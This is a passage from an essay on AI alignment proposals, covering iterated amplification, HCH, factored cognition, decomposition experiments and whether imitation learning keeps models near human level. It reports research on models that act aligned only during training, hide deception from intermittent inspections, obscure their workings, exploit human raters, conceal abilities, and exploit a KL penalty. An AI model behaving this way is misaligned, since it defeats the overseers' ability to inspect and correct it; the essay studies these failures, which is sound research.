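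The definition may not pick out a single system. If Hugh passes every question on unchanged, the copies form an endless chain and none of them does any work. A commenter suggested a worse case that also fits the definition, in which the machine always returns a message that brainwashes its reader into giving the same message as an answer. Christiano agreed that the definition can have many solutions and that designers would have to rule out the bad ones. The dispatcher avoids the endless chain by asking only about smaller sets of stops, so every branch ends at a problem she can solve alone. It is harder to say what "smaller" means for a question about economic policy.

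### Where the human-level bound applies

Imitative amplification limits each step to human level, but not the finished model or the system as a whole. Every copy in the tree does ten minutes of work that the dispatcher could do herself if given the sub-answers. The finished model is meant to do in one go what thousands of those copies would do.

One reader of *Humans Consulting HCH* argued that the tree only gives the answer Hugh would have reached by himself, but faster. In a sense this is right, since the tree contains only Hugh's own thinking. But people don't live for thousands of years or keep perfect notes, so the extra speed can let the tree answer questions that Hugh couldn't answer alone. Another reader asked what a tree of ten levels could achieve if each copy of Hugh had one day and could ask ten questions. Such a tree would do about 1.1 billion days of work, or three million years.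 Christiano guessed that this might be enough to get from no calculus to general relativity, at least if the copies could pass references to one another's work. The reader pointed out that one day isn't enough for a person to become fluent in calculus. Whether the work can be divided that well is the question of factored cognition.

The hope is that a very capable system would still behave like a group of people. *Solving hard scientific problems usually requires compelling insights* repeats Yudkowsky's summary that trustworthy imitation of human behavior would avoid many of the usual disasters. The essay describes this idea as less compelling than it once seemed, because the line between imitation and reinforcement learning has turned out to be blurry.

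A person could follow each step in the tree, but the model that imitates it may reach the same answers by a process that nobody could follow. The people in the tree therefore limit what the model learns to output, but we can't infer from this how the model works inside or whether it has learned stronger abilities that it doesn't show.

### Checking the model between rounds

Hubinger assesses two versions of imitative amplification, which deal with this gap differently, in terms of outer and inner alignment. Outer alignment is whether we would like a model that really was trying to do well on its training objective. For the delivery firm, the question is whether it would want a planner that sincerely tried to answer as the helped dispatcher would. Inner alignment is whether training produces a model that is actually trying to do well on that objective. A planner could fail here by giving the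 dispatcher's answers only because it had worked out that it was in training, and planning to do something else afterwards.

In the first version, intermittent oversight, the person inspects the model each time the training target changes. She gets help from the previous model, uses tools for looking inside the new one, and tries inputs designed to make it misbehave. The second version is called relaxed adversarial training. It makes the inspection part of the training objective:

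$$\min_M \; \text{(imitation loss)} + \lambda \cdot \text{(probability of catastrophe, as judged by } \text{Amp}(M))$$

where $\lambda$ sets how much the inspection counts.

The two versions have the same outer alignment because both aim at HCH. Hubinger thinks HCH has a good chance of being safe because it consists entirely of people, whom designers can choose and instruct. The instructions should ensure that the people do all the deliberate searching for good answers. Otherwise, ideas might spread through the tree because they are catchy rather than true. Hubinger adds that a model that imitates HCH perfectly must also be able to pass the inspection, or the two parts of the objective would conflict.

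Intermittent oversight can miss inner alignment failures because a model that becomes deceptive between two inspections may have learned to hide it by the second. The overseer is always at least as capable as the system the model was copying, but the model can overtake that system by finding a more compact way to do the same work, which it must do for the method to be practical. Relaxed adversarial training instead pushes the model away from deception throughout training. But a model trained to pass an inspection may learn to make its workings harder to read instead of learning to avoid deception.

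The overseer might check for myopia instead of looking for deception directly. A myopic model chooses its answer by a fixed standard, such as closeness to what HCH would say, and ignores the answer's effects. Hubinger gives an example of why this matters even for ordinary usefulness. The model's task is to predict what the person will write after consulting it, so a model that chose answers for their consequences could make its task easier by giving her simpler and less useful answers. Such a planner might tell the dispatcher that any order will do, because her next move is then easy to guess.

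Both versions could be training-competitive for mainly intellectual work, such as making decisions. Hubinger expects imitating human language to be an efficient way to learn such work, but not fine motor control. Either version could also fail because no model ever passes the inspection. Relaxed adversarial training uses more of the overseer's time but makes a model more likely to pass. Performance competitiveness is the same for both and depends on HCH. If the hardest problems require a flash of insight that no tree of people can reproduce, the method won't solve them. The people in the tree needn't be typical, however, since a developer would train them for the work.

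### Asking for ratings instead of demonstrations

Approval-based amplification keeps the helped person but changes her job from demonstrating to rating. $M$ proposes answers, and training makes it more likely to give those that $\text{Amp}(M)$ rates highly. William Saunders (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning in the Iterated Amplification Framework*, sets out the change to the model at each update. In simplified form, the two directions of change are

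$$\text{imitation:}\;\; \nabla \log M(A_{\text{person}} \mid Q) \qquad\qquad \text{approval:}\;\; J(A_{\text{model}}) \, \nabla \log M(A_{\text{model}} \mid Q)$$

where $J$ is the helped person's rating. Imitation makes her answer more likely. Approval starts from an answer the model came up with, and makes it more likely in proportion to her rating.

As with an approval-directed agent, the planner can now learn things that the dispatcher could judge but not demonstrate. Suppose she would route a 40-stop area from north to south, and the planner tries south to north, which avoids four right turns across traffic. This route would count as a mistake under imitation, but under approval she can check it with a few sub-questions and rate it above her own.

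The planner could also try a route that looks quick only because it allows 30 seconds for every delivery, including a piano. If she doesn't think to ask about the piano, the planner learns to hide slow stops where she won't look. Wei Dai warned, in reply to Saunders, that long enough training would eventually find an answer that exploits the judge, and would then make that answer more and more likely. Saunders agreed, and thought that imitation could have the same problem. He hoped that the judge could use more computing power as the model tried more answers, or could reject anything doubtful, though this would mean losing many good answers. He said that both ideas still had to be shown to work. Dai suggested quantilisation, which picks at random from the better answers instead of always taking the top one.

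Because of this search, approval-based amplification generally converges to a tree in which people alternate with models, rather than to HCH. Each model is trained to win the approval of the person who consults it. Hubinger finds it hard to guarantee anything about such a tree. He also expects the models to have more incentive to hide facts from the people inspecting them, although training them to be informative might instead make them more helpful to the inspectors. The approval signal could make training more efficient because judging an answer is usually easier than producing one, but he notes that a strong language model could also provide a rich signal by measuring how close an answer is to the person's.

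In principle, a rater could make approval work like imitation by writing her own answer before seeing the model's, then scoring the model's only on how close it is to hers. Hubinger doubts this would work in practice, because a persuasive answer could still affect how she scores it.

### Is it safer to know the destination?

Hubinger's case for imitation is that we know perfect success would produce HCH. No real model will reach it, but he still thinks it matters whether we would want the system with the best possible score. An objective that works well today only because models are too weak to find its loopholes may fail as they get better at pursuing it. If we would be happy with the best-scoring model, stronger optimisation is much less likely to turn a good objective into a bad one. HCH is made of people, so we can at least reason about its parts, but we can't do the same for a model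 that flatters a human judge as well as possible.

One reply was that society is also made of people, and it does things that no sensible individual would choose. A reader made the more basic objection that HCH is easy to make safe if you tell everyone in it to answer only simple arithmetic, so calling it safe means little unless you also say how capable it must be. Hubinger accepted this and restated his view as a comparison, saying that real people with careful instructions would be more likely to produce an uncompetitive HCH than an unsafe one. That is a considerable concession for a proposal that has to compete. Christiano describes the same tension in *Humans Consulting HCH*, writing that a more guarded human makes the system less capable but more likely to reflect that human's interests.

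Saunders questioned how different the two methods are. A person in the tree is free to list thousands of possible answers and choose the one that the other copies rate highest. Imitating that person would bring back the search for high ratings. Dai and Shah answered that imitation should copy what the person actually does with the copies' help, so if she searches only a little, the model should too. Saunders thought it would be hard to define an amount of searching that was safe but still left the system capable. This is a fair objection to the claim that imitation automatically avoids the problem, but the methods still aren't equivalent, because under imitation the people can at least decline to search.

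Christiano's more practical objection was that, as amplification goes on, the helped person becomes too capable for the model to copy exactly, and an approximate copy may not keep what was good about the original. A robot that moves its arm almost as a person does may still miss the glass. This is the block-stacking problem again, and it remains even if perfect imitation would be safe. Dai suggested that the helped person could simplify her answers, as a teacher does for a child, and try something easier whenever the model stopped learning. Imitative amplification is the version that is easiest to defend in its ideal form, but Christiano, who devised amplification, wrote in the discussion with Saunders that he usually had reinforcement learning in mind for the distillation step.

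### A reference book for the dispatcher

Consulting more copies can't produce a fact that none of them has learned. In the 2021 AXRP interview, Christiano gave the example of the Eiffel Tower's height, which nobody can work out by breaking the question into simpler ones. A network trained on a lot of data learns many such facts. People could in theory go through all that data themselves, but amplification works only if the model can do each of the smaller tasks, and a model that has learned the tower's height may be unable to look it up.

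His answer was imitative generalisation. Instead of training a network to make predictions, the developers use training to write a reference manual $z$ for people:

$$z^* = \arg\max_z \; \sum_i \log P_{\text{people}}(y_i \mid x_i, z)$$

Here $x_i$ is a past case, $y_i$ is what happened, and $P_{\text{people}}$ is the probability that people assign to the right result if they treat the manual as true. A good manual makes its readers good at predicting. They can then use it for other tasks, with or without further amplification.

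For the delivery firm, $x_i$ could be one day's route and $y_i$ the time it took. The line "The garden centre's loading bay fills up at 9:00" would improve dispatchers' predictions, so training would keep it. The dispatcher could then see why the van should go there first. She would still miss any pattern in the records that can't be written down in a form she can use, though a planner trained directly on driving times could learn it.

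## Can hard problems be split into steps a person could do?

The dispatcher could extend a planner from 8 stops to 200 because delivery routes divide fairly neatly by area. Imitative amplification assumes that most hard thinking divides in a similar way. Cognitive emulation needs a weaker version of this assumption, because its engineers can look at the whole design, but a person must be able to follow every step.

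The stronger version is factored cognition, the hypothesis that people can split hard thinking into small pieces, each done by someone who sees only that piece. Ought's *Factored Cognition* introduces it with a thought experiment in which you have 15 minutes for a task and can delegate up to 100 sub-tasks to copies of yourself. Each copy also gets 15 minutes, but works so fast that you see its answer immediately. If each of those copies can delegate to 100 more, the task gets about 2,500 hours of work from 10,101 people, more than a full-time employee does in a year. The hypothesis is that few problems would stay out of reach if you kept adding levels.

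### What nobody can learn in a day

Eliezer Yudkowsky made the best-known case against this in *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal* (2018), which includes Christiano's replies. In the version of the proposal they had discussed, each person in the tree works for at most a day, because nobody could collect enough training examples if each one took a month. Yudkowsky imagines people who start the day knowing only arithmetic and can understand algebra by the evening. He asks how any number of them could invent Hessian-free optimization, a way of training neural networks that uses second derivatives. He chose it because he knew of no everyday metaphor that would let someone who doesn't know calculus use it in a design.

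People might solve a hard problem in small steps by following rules that none of them understood. Yudkowsky compares this to the philosopher John Searle's Chinese room, where a person who speaks only English produces good Chinese by following written instructions. That person can't order the dish they like, because they don't know which symbols are about food. Kind and honest people who each carry out a tiny part of a huge calculation can't steer it towards good ends if none of them knows what it is for. If Yudkowsky is right, splitting up the work either fails on the hardest problems or solves them without the human judgement that was supposed to make it safe.

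He also doubts that more thinking always helps. Suppose a Go program finds better moves when it runs for longer, but only up to a point. Training a new program to copy the results of longer runs won't keep producing stronger players, because nothing outside the program shows which moves win. Wins and losses corrected AlphaGo during training, but amplification relies only on the opinions of the people in the tree.

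Christiano accepted that good parts don't guarantee a good whole. In his view, systems go wrong because of particular optimisation pressures, so he wants to start with weak agents that are free of those pressures, combine them without adding any, and repeat. He also agreed that amplification can't do better than letting a person think for as long as they like, but he expects people to reach good enough answers eventually, even if each has only a short time. On calculus, he argued that many people can share any knowledge that someone can write down formally, and that intuition mostly helps mathematicians reach conclusions faster than they would through formal steps.

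In the comments, one reader thought that working out how to upload a human brain would take the equivalent of at least a year of a competent scientist's reasoning. Christiano asked whether 100,000 scientists couldn't match that year by working for a week each, one after another. Together they would put in about 1,900 years, so they could waste nearly all of their time and still succeed. The reader accepted this but doubted that even 10 million scientists with ten minutes each could replace one scientist working for a week. A newcomer with a week can spend a day or two learning what the others have found and then add to it, but nobody can take in enough in ten minutes, so the people become "human transistors" in a machine that none of them understands. Another reader suspected that a week might also be too short, because a scientist could spend all of it catching up.

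Christiano's answer was to divide the knowledge as well as the work. One person can handle one part of a theory and a second another part, while a third refers to "whatever satisfies both". In the delivery firm, someone could ask one colleague about drivers' hours and another about loading times, and find out whether a plan is allowed without learning either subject. This is a good answer for checking a plan but a less convincing one for coming up with it. Christiano suggested that a tree could replace insight with a search through many proposals and a careful check of each. He acknowledged that such a search might find a proposal that fools the checkers, which is also Turner's objection to approval.

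Some skills exist only as one person's trained intuition, and no set of short questions will extract them, as Christiano also accepted. The tree would have to learn such a skill again from data, and he thought the main question was whether people without the training could still do that. In a newsletter summary of the exchange, Shah had a weak intuition that many important tasks don't divide easily, but was optimistic that experiments could settle the question.

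### Early tests with a program and with people

The first experiments tested the training loop with a hand-written program, instead of a human, splitting the problems. Christiano and colleagues used five artificial tasks, such as finding the shortest path through a network of 64 points. In one task, the model had to predict where an item would end up after the same shuffle of 64 items was repeated up to 63 times. For 40 shuffles, the program queried the model for the item's position after 20, then for where an item in that position would go after another 20. The program could look up the result of a single shuffle, but the model was never given the right answer to a longer question.

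The model learned all five tasks almost as quickly as one trained on correct answers, although each question took about twice as much computing. Learning how to split the tasks took between 6,000 and 24,000 calls to the program, whereas ordinary training needed tens of millions of correct answers. A developer who has a good way to divide a task can therefore teach it to a model with relatively few examples. But Christiano and colleagues wrote that the experiments gave no evidence about whether people can divide interesting real tasks.

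Ought tested this with human volunteers, who first split up tasks and solved them, and later split up the evaluation of experts' work. At one stage, more than 60 participants together contributed over 150 hours a week. In one experiment (Ought, 2020), each participant judged one step of an argument about a text. Without a supporting argument, participants did no better than chance at telling true claims from false ones. When the arguments had one or two levels of supporting claims, the participants' combined verdicts were better than chance.

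This shows that people who each see only part of an argument can sometimes catch a bad one together. However, the method was unreliable because participants often disagreed about whether a step was valid, even in arguments of only one to five steps. The project's goals had been much more ambitious, such as having people with little time solve the hardest exercise in a textbook they had never read.

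### What a 99% success rate comes to

EleutherAI tested GPT-3 on nested arithmetic expressions and found that it made more mistakes as the nesting got deeper. Small errors compound here, as they would in Conjecture's planner. A worker who gets each step right 99% of the time completes 100 steps without a mistake only about 37% of the time.

Voting is a cheaper remedy than the perfect building blocks that Conjecture wanted. Several copies of a model answer the same small question, and the system keeps asking until one answer is $k$ votes ahead of every other. If each vote is right with probability $p$ and all the wrong votes go to a single rival answer, which is the worst case, the right answer wins with probability

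$$P = \frac{p^k}{p^k + (1-p)^k}$$

With $p = 0.99$, this gives:

| Lead required | Chance of a wrong step | 100 steps all right | 1,048,575 steps all right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no voting) | 1 in 100 | 37% | practically 0 |
| 2 | 1 in 9,802 | 99.0% | practically 0 |
| 3 | 1 in 970,300 | 99.99% | 34% |
| 4 | 1 in 96 million | 99.9999% | 98.9% |

Reaching a lead of four votes takes slightly more than four votes per step on average, and for a task a thousand times longer, the lead needs to be only one or two votes bigger. With a lead of two, all 200 of the delivery firm's steps would go right 98% of the time, compared with 13% without voting.

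These figures assume that voters make their mistakes independently and that every step is equally hard. Suppose instead that 99 of the 100 steps succeed 99.6% of the time and the last one only 40% of the time. The average is still 99%, but the whole task succeeds 27% of the time without voting, 23% with a lead of three, and 16% with a lead of four. Voting makes the most common answer more likely to win, so it lowers accuracy on any step where the most common answer is wrong.

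### A million moves without a mistake

The most striking success in splitting a problem into small steps used the Towers of Hanoi puzzle. The player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, using a third as a spare, one disk at a time and never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, this takes at least $2^{20}-1 = 1{,}048{,}575$ moves. In 2025, leading models that wrote out all the moves themselves could usually solve the puzzle with five or six disks, but almost never with many more.

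*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) gave each move in a Towers of Hanoi puzzle to a separate call of gpt-4.1-mini, a small and fairly cheap OpenAI model. Each call received the position of the disks, the previous move and the strategy, and returned the next move and the new position. The system accepted a move only when it had a lead of three votes. It also discarded any answer that was badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens, because a long answer is often a sign that the model's reasoning has gone wrong. The system made all 1,048,575 moves without an error.

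The assumption that errors are independent held up well enough, though not perfectly. In a trial that ran 10,000 randomly chosen steps twice, no step went wrong both times. But in the full run, the first two votes were both wrong more often than independent errors would predict, until the researchers discarded the suspicious answers. One step needed 18 votes. In the wrong answers that Meyerson and colleagues print for that step, the model had read the list of disks on one peg upside down and treated the biggest disk as the top one. Two of those answers gave the same illegal move.

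The strategy in the prompt leaves the model almost nothing to work out. If the last move didn't involve the smallest disk, the model moves that disk one peg clockwise. Otherwise, it makes the only legal move that leaves the smallest disk in place. Meyerson and colleagues chose this set-up to separate carrying out a plan from having the insight to make one, and tested only the first. The result is strong evidence that many unreliable workers can together follow a known procedure almost perfectly. It provides very little evidence about Yudkowsky's people with one day to learn calculus, because the researchers supplied the insight by supplying the procedure.

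### Steps that every voter gets wrong

A less famous puzzle shows what happens when a few steps are much harder than the rest. In Checkers Jumping, two blocks of $n$ pieces on a line have to swap places by sliding and jumping, which takes $(n+1)^2-1$ moves. Pushkin and Abbé (2026), in *LEAD*, again gave the models the winning strategy and had them make one move per call. OpenAI's o4-mini solved the following shares of 50 runs:

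| Pieces on each side | Moves | One move per call | With voting | Looking ahead when voters disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 143 | 14% | 76% | 100% |
| 12 | 168 | 0% | 16% | 56% |
| 13 | 195 | 0% | 0% | 76% |

These tasks are thousands of times shorter than the 20-disk puzzle, yet voting failed. o4-mini rarely made a mistake on most steps, but with 12 or more pieces a side it got a few steps wrong more than half the time. On those steps, more votes only confirmed the same wrong answer. GPT-5.2, a stronger OpenAI model, had the same trouble with larger puzzles. With voting, it solved the puzzle in every run at 14 pieces a side and in none at 15.

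The remedy was to make each worker's task a little bigger. When the voters disagreed about a move, the system asked the model to predict eight moves, from the current position and from the one before it, and counted votes across these overlapping predictions. A model that sees where a bad move leads can choose a different one. A worker who sees only one position can't do this, and the next worker can't tell that anything went wrong. Pushkin and Abbé still found that some splitting was essential, because models that wrote out the whole solution at once usually did worse. They also found that different models failed on different steps, so a mixed group of voters might do better. This doesn't obviously help imitative amplification, which uses copies of one model throughout the tree.

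The result partly supports Yudkowsky, since workers who saw too little context made mistakes that adding more workers could not correct. But they were missing only eight moves of context, far less than one person builds up in a year of thinking.

### Who decides where to cut?

In both puzzles the researchers decided what counted as a step. Most hard problems aren't already divided into steps, so someone has to find the steps as well as do them. *Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025) describes a system in which the model divides the problem itself. The system stores a long input outside the model, which writes short programs to inspect it, cut it up and send the parts to fresh copies of a model. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) describes each copy in such systems as reading only its own part of the work and returning only an answer, which is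 close to what factored cognition requires.

The gains on long inputs were large. One test asked questions about pairs of entries in a long list. GPT-5 scored 0.1 out of 100 when it read the list directly, even though the list was short enough to read in one go. It scored 43.9 when it could use code but not call copies of itself, 58.0 with one level of copies and 76.0 with three. But on a related test, the open model Qwen3-Coder's score fell from 48.0 with one level of copies to 26.0 with two, because it often wrote faulty code and the copies it called did the same.

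A list of entries is easy to cut up, since each pair needs the same treatment. Zhang and colleagues also tried a harder benchmark in which each problem consists of sub-problems that depend on one another. They ran GPT-5.2 alone, then with one level of copies, and then with copies and written hints on how to divide the problems:

| Subject | Model alone | With copies | With copies and hints |
|---|---|---|---|
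| Mathematics | 26.0% | 5.6% | 32.0% |
| Computer science | 40.4% | 11.0% | 46.0% |
| Chemistry | 37.0% | 50.0% | 52.0% |
| Logic | 53.6% | 86.7% | 99.0% |
| Chess | 36.6% | 93.0% | 99.0% |

In mathematics and computer science, the model did far worse when it had to find its own way of splitting the problem than when it tried to solve the problem directly. With hints, it did better than it had when solving directly. So it could solve the pieces but had trouble finding them. Some of the improvement in logic and chess probably came from being able to run code.

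The same difficulty arises outside the laboratory. In *Multi-Modal Agents for Power Distribution Defect Detection* (2026), an AI agent had to divide up the inspection of electrical equipment with little knowledge of the field. It needlessly split single areas into several and assigned inspections of equipment that didn't exist. *TaReD* (2026) points out that even a division that reads sensibly can produce sub-tasks that no available tool can carry out. It addresses this by showing the model how the tools relate to one another before the model divides the work.

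Steps that are each done well can also combine into a bad result. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of how AI agents fail, reports that agents often meet most of the requirements for a travel plan but still produce one that fails overall. It also finds that as tasks get longer, the chance of finishing without a mistake falls faster than it would at a constant error rate, perhaps because agents seldom notice and correct early errors.

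The delivery firm could have this trouble too. Suppose the dispatcher splits the 200 stops along the river, which looks natural on the map, but the quickest plan crosses the bridge twice. No copy that sees only one bank can find that plan, however many copies vote. Voting is also harder here than in a puzzle. There are 40,320 ways to order 8 stops, and several may be about equally good, so sensible copies may never give exactly the same answer. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that voting on insights would need a looser way of matching answers, and that some tasks may have no workable division, or none that is practical to find.

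A multiplication experiment began to test whether a system could find the steps itself. Some model calls proposed ways to split a problem in two, others voted on the proposals, and others solved the parts and combined the results. The system multiplied five-digit numbers perfectly and six-digit numbers with about 95% accuracy. This goes further than the puzzle because the system chose its own divisions, but schoolchildren learn a standard way to divide a long multiplication. No comparable test exists for inventing something like Hessian-free optimization, so the experiments haven't settled the argument between Yudkowsky and Christiano. They do suggest that people who propose to split hard problems should worry at least as much about finding the pieces as about getting each one right.

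### The splitters weren't trained only to imitate people

None of these recent tests used a model trained only to imitate people. Models such as o4-mini and GPT-5.2 learned to reason partly through outcome-based training, so their success on the pieces doesn't show that a pure imitator would do as well. A person also didn't divide the work the way imitative amplification calls for. The researchers fixed the steps in the puzzles, and the models chose most of the divisions elsewhere.

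Models can also learn how to split problems by being rewarded for results. Zhang and colleagues trained a small Qwen model to work recursively by rewarding it only for correct answers on inputs of about 64,000 tokens, and it could then handle inputs of a million tokens. They improved another small model by training it on 1,000 records of a larger model at work, which is distillation from a machine instead of a person. If these turn out to be the best ways to learn how to split problems, developers will be tempted to use outcome-based training for the step that was supposed to keep the reasoning human.

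## Would these systems stay near human level?

A human-level bound is useful only if the finished system stays within it. Chess is a good test case because ratings measure players' skill precisely and the website Lichess has recorded more than a billion games between people.

### Chess programs that play like a club player

For years, programmers made chess engines easier to beat by limiting how far ahead they looked. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (McIlroy-Young et al., 2020) found that this makes an engine weaker without making it play more like a person. Weakened versions of Stockfish, a leading engine, predicted only 33% to 41% of the moves people made, and every version predicted strong players' moves better than weak players' moves.

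They then trained nine networks, called Maia, by imitation learning. Each network learned from 12 million games between players in one 100-point rating band, with bands from 1100 to 1900. (The average rating on Lichess was about 1525.) Without looking ahead, Maia picks the move a player in its band would be most likely to make. Each network predicted moves most accurately for players in or near its own band, and the best accuracies ranged from 50.8% for the 1100 network to 52.9% for the 1900 network. A perfect score is impossible because two players with the same rating often choose different moves in the same position.

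*Maia-2* (Tang, Jiao and colleagues, 2024) replaced the nine networks with a single one that takes the players' ratings as an input, and this network predicted 53.25% of moves on its own test. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) introduced the latest version, Maia-3, in May 2026. Maia-3 predicted 57.1% of moves on a test where Maia-2 predicted 52.0% and the original Maia 51.6%. Monroe and colleagues also put the same type of network into Leela, an engine that learns by playing against itself. Leela gained more than 100 rating points and won tournaments against Stockfish. Maia-3 therefore plays at human level because it learned to predict human moves, not because its architecture limits it to that level.

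Predicting single moves well doesn't guarantee the right strength over a whole game. In *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search*, Zhang, Jacob and colleagues (2024) trained a system called Allie to imitate people, using only human games. They tested four versions of it, along with Maia, in 7,483 games against people on Lichess. When Allie was set only to match its opponents' strength, it performed at 1134 against players rated 1100, but only at 2136 against players rated 2500. Strong players calculate ahead, and a network that chooses moves without searching can't copy that. The researchers then added a small search, which ran longer in positions where a person would think for longer, and Allie performed at 2528 against the strongest group. The search averaged 50 simulated continuations per move, whereas engines like AlphaZero examine at least tens of thousands of positions. The researchers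 chose that amount, so Allie's level depended partly on a setting that someone could increase.

### A crowd can beat its members

The Maia network trained on 1100-rated players had a Lichess blitz rating of 1487, according to *Neural Networks for Chess* (2022). A likely reason is that 1100-rated players blunder in different ways, so Maia avoids most individual blunders by playing the group's most popular move.

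Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, tested this directly. They trained networks on Lichess games but removed all players above a certain rating. The networks trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached about 1500, but only at a very low temperature. Temperature is a setting that controls how strongly a model favours its most likely answers. If the model gives action $a$ the probability $p(a)$, then at temperature $\tau$ it chooses $a$ with probability

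$$p_\tau(a) = \frac{p(a)^{1/\tau}}{\sum_b p(b)^{1/\tau}}$$

Suppose 40% of dispatchers facing the same situation pick the best next stop, and the rest divide evenly among six worse ones. A planner that copies them faithfully, at temperature 1, also picks the best stop 40% of the time. At temperature 0.5 it picks that stop 73% of the time, and at 0.1 almost always. Lowering the temperature works like holding a vote among the dispatchers. At temperature 1 the planner only reproduces their average, which can't be better than the best of them. Zhang and colleagues prove this for experts who all face the same mix of situations.

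In chess, most of the benefit of the lower temperature came from a few positions. The estimated chance of winning rose by about 2 percentage points on average, but by more than 5 in some positions, probably ones where a blunder decides the game.

The network trained on players rated up to 1500 didn't beat its sources. Zhang and colleagues suspect that its training games were too alike. Random mistakes may roughly explain the gap between a 1000-rated player and a 1500-rated one, but they don't explain the gap between 1500 and 2000. If every dispatcher in town avoids the ring road for no good reason, the route chosen by their vote will avoid it too. Zhang and colleagues stress that a model's ability to remove errors isn't evidence that it can find solutions beyond a human expert.

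*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) held that a perfect imitator can only do as well as its source, and that superhuman results usually come from doing what people do faster and more consistently. This is still roughly right for a model that imitates one person, but a model that imitates many people can gain more. In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (2025), Abreu, Zhang and colleagues trained a small language model on invented facts supplied by simulated experts. When 100 experts each knew only 20% of the facts and made independent errors about the rest, the model answered more than 80% of questions correctly. It could also do well when each expert knew only a tiny part of the subject, if they wrote mostly about that part.

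Abreu and colleagues describe another way a system could outperform the experts it learns from, by combining facts that no single expert has all of. One dispatcher may know that the market closes the high street on Tuesdays, and another that the bank's only entrance is on the high street. A planner trained on both could avoid sending a van to the bank on a Tuesday, although neither dispatcher would have known to.

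A planner that copies one dispatcher therefore stays much closer to human level than one that copies 500. Language models copy far more people than that, because developers train them on almost all the text they can get. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) gives this breadth as a main reason imitation wouldn't keep an AI's abilities within human limits.

### Predicting a person and being one

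Even a model that learned from one person might need abilities that the person lacks. Yudkowsky argues in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* that predicting text can be harder than writing it. Someone who writes "2,491 = 47 × 53" can pick the two primes and multiply them. A model that has seen only "2,491 =" has to factor the number to predict what comes next. Yudkowsky didn't expect language models to factor the products of large primes, but he thought the example showed that the writer's intelligence doesn't limit how hard the prediction task can be.

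The same goes for mistakes. The dispatcher forgets a lunch closure by accident, but a model that predicts which closure she will forget needs information about both the closure and her memory. If it then imitates her, it will make her mistake on purpose.

In the comments on *GPTs are predictors not imitators*, one reader objected to Yudkowsky's statement that language models' task is harder than being a human. The reader argued that brains also predict their next sensory input, and that doing this perfectly would be as hard as predicting the internet perfectly. Yudkowsky agreed that it would be wrong to compare the two tasks at perfect performance, but said he was answering people who think an AI can't become smarter than the writers it learns to imitate. *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* argues, like the reader, that people are predictors in the same sense as language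 models.

Another reader saw no reason to think that a network of realistic size, trained on a realistic amount of data, would ever predict that well. The objection is fair, because the argument shows that training keeps rewarding improvement past human level but not how far a real network will get. A later reviewer said the question had become academic by 2024, because developers no longer trained their models only to predict human text.

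*Playing Dumb* (2026) provides direct evidence for the actor comparison. Jiao, Eilender and colleagues studied positions in which Maia-2 blunders when set to a low rating but finds the best move when set to a high one. They could read 172 chess concepts, such as a threat to a particular piece, from the network's internal state with about 96% accuracy at every rating. They then retrained only the last layer, which turns that state into a move. In the lowest rating group, this raised the share of best moves from 14.4% to 82.8%.

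So Maia-2 still represents the threat when it plays like a beginner who misses it. This shows that a model can behave at a chosen human level while its abilities are higher, and that a small amount of retraining can bring out those abilities. It doesn't prove Yudkowsky's stronger claim, because Maia-2 also learned from strong players' games, and Jiao and colleagues retrained it on the moves it already chose at its highest setting. A network trained only on beginners' games might have much less hidden ability.

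### A thousand fast dispatchers

Copies and speed can take a system past human level even if imitation is perfect. If the delivery firm runs 1,000 copies of the planner for eight hours overnight, each thinking at ten times the dispatcher's speed, they do

$$1{,}000 \times 10 \times 8 = 80{,}000$$

hours of her work by morning. At 2,000 hours a year, this is 40 years, or roughly her whole career.

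The firm's benefit from those hours depends on the job. If each copy makes its own plan, and the plans average 177 minutes with a standard deviation of 3 minutes, the best of the 1,000 will take about 167 minutes. The dispatcher might make a plan that good about once in 1,600 working days. The gain would be smaller if the copies tended to make the same choices. The firm also has to identify the best plan, which is easy for driving time but hard for, say, a policy on drivers' pay. Choosing the best plan by its result brings back some pressure towards whatever scores well, even though the planner wasn't trained on results.

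Extra copies help less when each step depends on the one before. A project that would take one person ten years of thinking would take 83 days for one copy running day and night. The other 999 copies can't speed it up unless somebody finds a way to divide the work. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* adds that copies can share what they learn much faster than people can talk or write, so they may lose less time to coordination than a human team of the same size.

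### Parts that bring their own abilities

Few developers would train every part of a system from scratch on human demonstrations. They would start with an existing model, which may have learned from results or from a stronger system. Monroe and colleagues mention networks that play chess at grandmaster level without search because they learned from a strong engine's evaluations. If Conjecture had used such a network to suggest "a few plausible moves" to its human-like chess player, the program would have looked human in design but played far better than most people.

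Developers often try to keep outcome-based training close to human behaviour by penalising a model for moving away from an imitator. The usual penalty compares the new policy $\pi$ with the imitator $\beta$:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \beta) = \sum_a \pi(a) \log \frac{\pi(a)}{\beta(a)}$$

*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows how this can fail. In an unfamiliar situation, an imitator can't predict with certainty what the person would do, so it must assign some probability to actions the person would never take. Say it assigns a 1 in 1,000 chance to marking every parcel as delivered while the vans are still at the depot. The penalty for a planner that always does this is only $\log 1{,}000 \approx 6.9$. If the firm could compare the planner with the dispatcher herself, who would never do it, the penalty would be infinite.

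Cohen and colleagues' theorem is about an idealised imitator that considers every possible program. Once something simple and unprecedented happens, there is a policy that earns almost the maximum reward for a small penalty, however well the people the imitator learned from behaved. Collecting more data from those people reduces the problem extremely slowly. Cohen and colleagues also trained a real language model in this way and found that it exploited the imitator's uncertainty, with results they call bad but not catastrophic. The danger is greatest for a design that adds outcome-based training to an imitator and relies on the imitator to keep the system's behaviour human-like.

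### Asking only for what a person could have written

One safeguard is for developers to be careful about what they ask for. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger et al., 2023) considers models that predict text rather than pursue goals. If such a model predicts a person's work, the result can't be better than what some conceivable person could do. The developer gets better work by describing a situation in which a better document would exist. But each request for more impressive work requires the model to predict from a less likely situation, which adds risk.

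One of those risks is that the model stops predicting a person. It has to guess who wrote a document, and an extraordinary document is more likely to come from an AI:

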